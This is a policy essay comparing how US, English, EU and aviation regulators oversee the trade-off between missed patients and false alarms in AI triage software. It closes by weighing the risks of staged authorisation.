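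Suppose a company sells triage software to emergency departments. A nurse enters the patient's age, symptoms and measurements such as pulse, and the software estimates the chance that the patient will deteriorate dangerously within four hours. If that chance is above a cut-off, the software displays "see now". Otherwise it displays "can wait". Of every 10,000 people who arrive, 200 will deteriorate.

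| Cut-off | Told "see now" | Of these, will deteriorate | Will deteriorate but told to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 160 | 40 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 180 | 20 |

With the lower cut-off, the system finds 20 more of the patients in danger but raises 280 more false alarms, or 14 for each extra patient found. Every false alarm makes somebody else wait longer. On a quiet morning the delay does little harm, but with 30 people waiting and two doctors on duty, another patient could die. The company sets the cut-off at 5% everywhere.

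### The American exemption

Congress took some decision-support software out of the FDA's hands in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in guidance, most recently in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

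1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a healthcare professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

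The last criterion matters most because it leaves the checking to the professional. Under the statute, it depends on what the developer intends the software to do, and a developer can sincerely intend doctors to think for themselves without measuring whether they do. In the intensive care simulation, the advice often changed what physicians prescribed.

In 2022 the FDA excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion, citing automation bias as one reason, since a hurried doctor has less chance to weigh the advice against other information. The January 2026 guidance moves the exclusion to the fourth criterion, because the FDA holds that a professional making a time-critical decision cannot independently review the basis for the advice. Covington considers the practical effect unchanged and notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

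Emergency triage is time-critical by almost any definition, so the triage company would have to go to the FDA. The company might also sell a version that sorts referral letters for a specialist clinic, where patients wait weeks to be seen. That version has a similar cut-off, which sets how many false alarms to accept for each serious case found early. If it shows its reasoning and meets the other criteria, the FDA does not have to review it. The exemption depends on whether the doctor has time to check, but even a doctor with plenty of time can miss a bad trade-off, particularly if the bias shows only across many patients.

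The guidance doesn't settle what to do about language models. The FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that it doesn't specifically mention AI and that the agency issued it without seeking public comment. Covington lists chatbots for clinicians among the products whose position remains unclear. A language model's written reasoning may not match the cause of its answer, so it is hard to see how anyone could review the basis of that answer, even though the model can produce text that appears to explain it. In October 2026 American and British officials were still discussing rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

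### When only one option is "clinically appropriate"

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software exempt from the device rules had to offer a list of options even when only one made medical sense, which developers found awkward. The FDA has kept its reading of the law but now exercises enforcement discretion, so it does not intend to apply the device rules to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate". One example is software that uses a patient's symptoms and history to suggest a specific approved drug for the doctor to consider.

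As written, this rule is sensible for trade-offs. When the choice to stay on anticoagulants depends on the patient's values, continuing and stopping are both appropriate, so software that displayed only "continue" would fall outside the FDA's concession. The developer would have to show both options or accept regulation of the software as a device.

Covington observes that the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate. The developer makes the first judgement, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that no real trade-off exists. It might also have the average patient in mind. "Continue" may be the only appropriate advice for most people in a category, while a few, such as the patient on her way to Antarctica, have good reason to stop.

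A list also doesn't guarantee that anyone notices the trade-off, because a busy doctor may choose the first item. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines, and wants developers to put the details that matter for the decision first. But guidelines also contain value judgements, and software that repeated the unexplained risk categories for blood clots would still be citing an acceptable source.

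### Software that the FDA does review

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines how it is reviewed. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that most AI devices have been placed in Class II, for moderate risk, so they generally reach the market through a 510(k) notification. In a 510(k), the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

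A reviewer can accept that a new tool is no worse than an earlier one without judging the balance it strikes between missed patients and false alarms. For example, an earlier triage tool might flag 1,000 people in 10,000 and find 175 of the 200 who will deteriorate, while the new tool flags the same number and finds 180. The new tool is at least as good on both counts, so the comparison gives the reviewer no reason to ask whether finding one more patient justifies 14 false alarms. The earlier tool's balance becomes the standard by default. If the new tool found 180 people but flagged 1,200, the reviewer would have to weigh five extra patients found against 195 extra false alarms, and equivalence would not help.

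A company with no earlier device to compare with its own can make a "de novo" request if the risk is low or moderate. The FDA then has to weigh the probable benefits directly against the probable risks. Its staff would confront the trade-off most openly in this kind of review, but they would still weigh it for the whole population of intended users. They can establish that a 5% cut-off does more good than harm across American emergency departments without establishing whether it does so in a small department on a Saturday night.

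The FDA can also approve some software changes in advance through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The developer submits the plan before the device goes on sale. According to the Digital Medicine Society, the plan describes the modifications the developer expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes later without a new application.

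For the triage tool, a plan might permit yearly retraining as long as the software finds at least 88% of the patients who will deteriorate and flags at most 12% of arrivals. The company could then go from flagging 1,000 arrivals and finding 180 of these patients to flagging 800 and finding 176. Four more patients in danger would be told to wait, and 196 fewer people would get a false alarm. Only some departments would welcome that change, but the FDA would have approved both trade-offs in advance. Approving such a plan comes close to certifying a range of trade-offs. The plan's value depends on whether somebody has justified the 88% and the 12% or just chose figures the software was sure to meet.

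Critics think regulators still rely too much on review before approval. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, argues that the FDA built its review for physical devices and predictable software. On this view, validation before sale is still necessary but not sufficient, because failures that are rare or caused by gradual shifts in the data take time to appear.

### Two safety cases in the NHS

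Unlike the American system, England's requires an examination of the software in the place where people will use it. The DCB0129 standard applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* traces both standards back to 2009 and dates the current versions to 2018. Under both, a clinical safety officer oversees the safety work. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's role can include running hazard workshops, reviewing the hazard log and the safety case report, and evaluating the evidence that risks "have been mitigated or accepted".

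A risk marked "accepted" in a hazard log can conceal a context-dependent trade-off. The triage company's log would probably list a patient in danger who is told to wait. A careful officer would add the opposite hazard, a patient who waits too long because of other people's false alarms. The company might accept some of each on condition that a nurse rechecks everyone in the waiting room every half hour. The hospital would then be responsible for meeting that condition. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises the NHS, notes that hospitals have the right to ask for the manufacturer's safety case report, including any controls the manufacturer has transferred to them.

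The hospital's own assessment then has to account for local conditions. If only one triage nurse works at night, the half-hourly recheck won't happen, and the hospital needs a different cut-off, another nurse or different software. Of all the checks in the three regimes, this one comes closest to testing whether the balance suits the particular department.

The arrangement is weaker than it sounds, partly because a single general practice may not have anyone with the expertise. NHS England suggests that such a practice ask its commissioning organisation for advice. The standards also have less legal force than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* suggests. It tells developers that the guidance is "legally required", but the background to the review describes the duty on health bodies as one to "have regard to" the standards. Parliament has since provided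 for a duty to comply, and in February 2026 it extended that power to cover suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers only when it revises the standards.

NHS England may soon revise its digital clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. Participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory and could not name an adequate replacement. However, they identified gaps in AI governance and in monitoring after launch, and thought the existing means of enforcing compliance were insufficient. A public consultation followed and closed in September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

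### The National Commission

Medical device law applies alongside these standards, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces it. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people.

According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission expects that under the current framework "it will become more difficult and impractical to identify and assure changes" before they reach the market, as developers produce more adaptive and "context-dependent" devices. The commission was writing about changes to devices, and did not conclude that nobody can assess such a device before its first use. It was also concerned with performance that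 varies between settings, but a triage tool could perform identically in every hospital and still strike the wrong balance in half of them.

The commission also found that companies classify many AI devices themselves as Class I, the lowest-risk class, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks. The commission believes some of these devices may need more oversight than self-registration. If the triage company could place its tool in Class I, device law would not require an outside body to examine the 5% cut-off, and the two safety cases would be the only checks before use.

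The main proposal for new products is staged authorisation. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once it had shown that it was safe and performed well in practice. HTN adds that the first sites could be healthcare providers that had shown they were ready for AI. All AI devices would then be monitored for as long as they were in use. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who chaired the commission's technology group, argues that regulators "can't rely on a single point of approval and assume the job is done" because generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances and can change after launch.

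As part of the research, the Health Foundation and Ipsos held workshops with 78 members of the public. One principle from the workshops was that AI should not result in worse care for any group. This is demanding but achievable for software that reads scans, but software that orders a queue can't meet it literally unless capacity grows. In the triage example, people in severe pain but no danger would probably wait longer than they do now. As with the surgical waiting list, the principle alone isn't enough to decide whether that counts as worse care for a group.

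The government accepted all 44 of the AI Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026. On staged authorisation, however, MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) commits only to exploring new pathways, so companies can't apply for it as of December 2026. The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by the end of December 2026, a consultation in 2027 on how to classify them, and a full timetable by spring 2027. The third phase of its AI Airlock, a scheme for trying out regulation on real products, will concentrate on monitoring devices after they go into use.

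### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers many sectors and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Articles 9 to 15 set out these duties, which include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*).

The Act requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and to test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify who judges this, so the provider makes the first judgement. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act also explicitly requires the design to help them stay aware of automation bias. For the triage tool, this might mean showing the nurse the estimated risk as well as the words "can wait".

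In a conformity assessment, a provider shows before sale that a system meets the requirements. Providers of most stand-alone systems do this assessment themselves. AI in a medical device goes through the assessment already required under device law, often with an independent organisation called a notified body. The triage tool could fall into both categories, because the Act lists emergency patient triage among its stand-alone high-risk uses and the tool would probably also be a medical device.

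Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A cautious triage company would prepare for the earlier date. Until then, European device law still requires it to show that the risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients.

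Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay occurred partly because companies lacked technical standards for turning the legal duties into working procedures. Such standards should clarify how to document a risk and test for it. They are less likely to specify how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid one missed emergency.

The three regimes would therefore have examined different parts of the same cut-off:

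| | United States | NHS in England | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks before use | The FDA, because triage is time-critical | The company's safety officer, then the hospital's | The company, probably with a notified body |
| What they examine about the 5% cut-off | Whether the results match an earlier device's, or whether benefits outweigh risks overall | Whether each hazard is acceptable, given this hospital's staff and patients | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable and nurses can override the advice |
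| What they leave to the nurse | Patients who don't fit | Patients who don't fit, and any controls the company has passed on | Oversight, with awareness of automation bias |
| What they leave for later | Reports of harm, and changes under an approved plan | Updates to both safety cases, with closer monitoring proposed | Monitoring by the provider after sale |

Each regime would require somebody to look at the number of missed patients. Only the hospital's own safety case would be likely to cover Saturday night, and none of the three regimes has a rule for choosing between 5% and 10%.

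### How aviation fixes the conditions

Aviation authorities approve some automated advice that pilots have to follow within seconds. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II, which instructs pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Pilots are supposed to comply even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite.

This system also involves a trade-off, because an instruction to descend reduces the danger from the other aircraft but increases the danger from the ground. The designers therefore restricted where the system may give advice. Near the ground it stops telling pilots to descend, and at roughly 1,000 feet it stops giving any instructions to manoeuvre. Approval depends on a defined operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system has to work, and the aircraft's instruments can detect whether those conditions hold.

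Medicine could adopt some of this approach. The triage company could seek approval only for adults in departments with fewer than 20 people waiting, and have the software display nothing when 20 or more are waiting. It could then seek separate approval, with a different cut-off, for crowded departments. A computer could then measure part of the context, and a regulator could test it.

The rest of the context is harder to define. Unlike an altimeter, which can detect that the ground is close, no instrument will detect that a patient dreads a bleed or looks after a disabled husband. Patients' interests also conflict. Everyone aboard two converging aircraft wants to avoid a collision, but patients in a waiting room each want to be seen before the others, so even a perfect definition of the domain would not settle who should go first.

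### Who should go first?

The best argument for staged authorisation is that every new tool has to be used on some patients first, and it is better to start with a few under close observation. If the triage tool told 10% of deteriorating patients to wait in tests but 15% in real departments, then in a pilot with 10,000 arrivals, 200 of them deteriorating, it would miss about 30 patients instead of 20. Ten more people would get worse in the waiting room. If 100 hospitals of that size had all started using the tool at once, it would be 1,000 more people over the same period.

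Waiting for more evidence also harms patients if the tool is better than what hospitals do now, and hospitals can collect some of that evidence only by using the tool. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, told the MHRA that performance can change once systems are in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the logs from Bern and New York support his claim.

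The objection is that the first patients bear a risk so that later ones can have a safer product. The National Health Council, an American organisation, warns that premature use can create new dangers if validation is insufficient or if nobody has properly defined how staff and software should work together. It wants any phased approval to come with strong monitoring after launch. But monitoring protects later patients better than current ones. In the pilot above, a regulator might decide to stop the tool at 28 missed patients, because a tool with the promised 10% rate would reach that number less than one time in 20. The regulator would then catch the faulty tool only about two times in three. If the pilot were twice as long and the limit adjusted to match, the regulator would catch it about nine times in ten, but the tool would have missed 20 extra patients by the end.

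Emergency patients are also poorly placed to agree to this. Someone with chest pain goes to the nearest hospital and is unlikely to drive to another because the first is trying out new software, so redress matters more for these patients than for volunteers in a trial. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, welcomes the government's commitment to clear routes to redress "when things go wrong". A patient harmed at the learner stage has a strong claim to compensation without having to prove negligence, though the government has not promised this.

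A regulator can reduce the risk by learning as much as possible before the advice reaches anyone. The triage tool could first run silently, as the AI Clinician did, while nurses decided as usual. The hospital would learn which deteriorating patients the tool would have recommended should wait, without making anyone wait because of it. A silent trial can't show how nurses respond to the advice or how false alarms affect the queue, so the tool would still have to be used on some patients to answer those questions, but fewer questions would remain by then.

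Hospitals that can demonstrate their readiness for AI will probably have more staff and better records than most, which makes them safer places to start a pilot. For the same reason, their results would be a poor guide to how a system performs in a small department with one nurse at night, where the mix of patients and the consequences of a false alarm are different. A second stage in ordinary hospitals would be worth the delay, with separate limits and separate permission to stop the pilot.

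The comparison with learner drivers fails at the final test, because a driving examiner has an agreed marking scheme and staged authorisation still needs one. If the MHRA counted only missed emergencies, a tool that labelled nearly every patient "see now" would pass easily but make the queue longer. The regulator would also have to limit how much longer other patients wait, and decide before the pilot starts how many extra hours of waiting it would accept for each emergency found.
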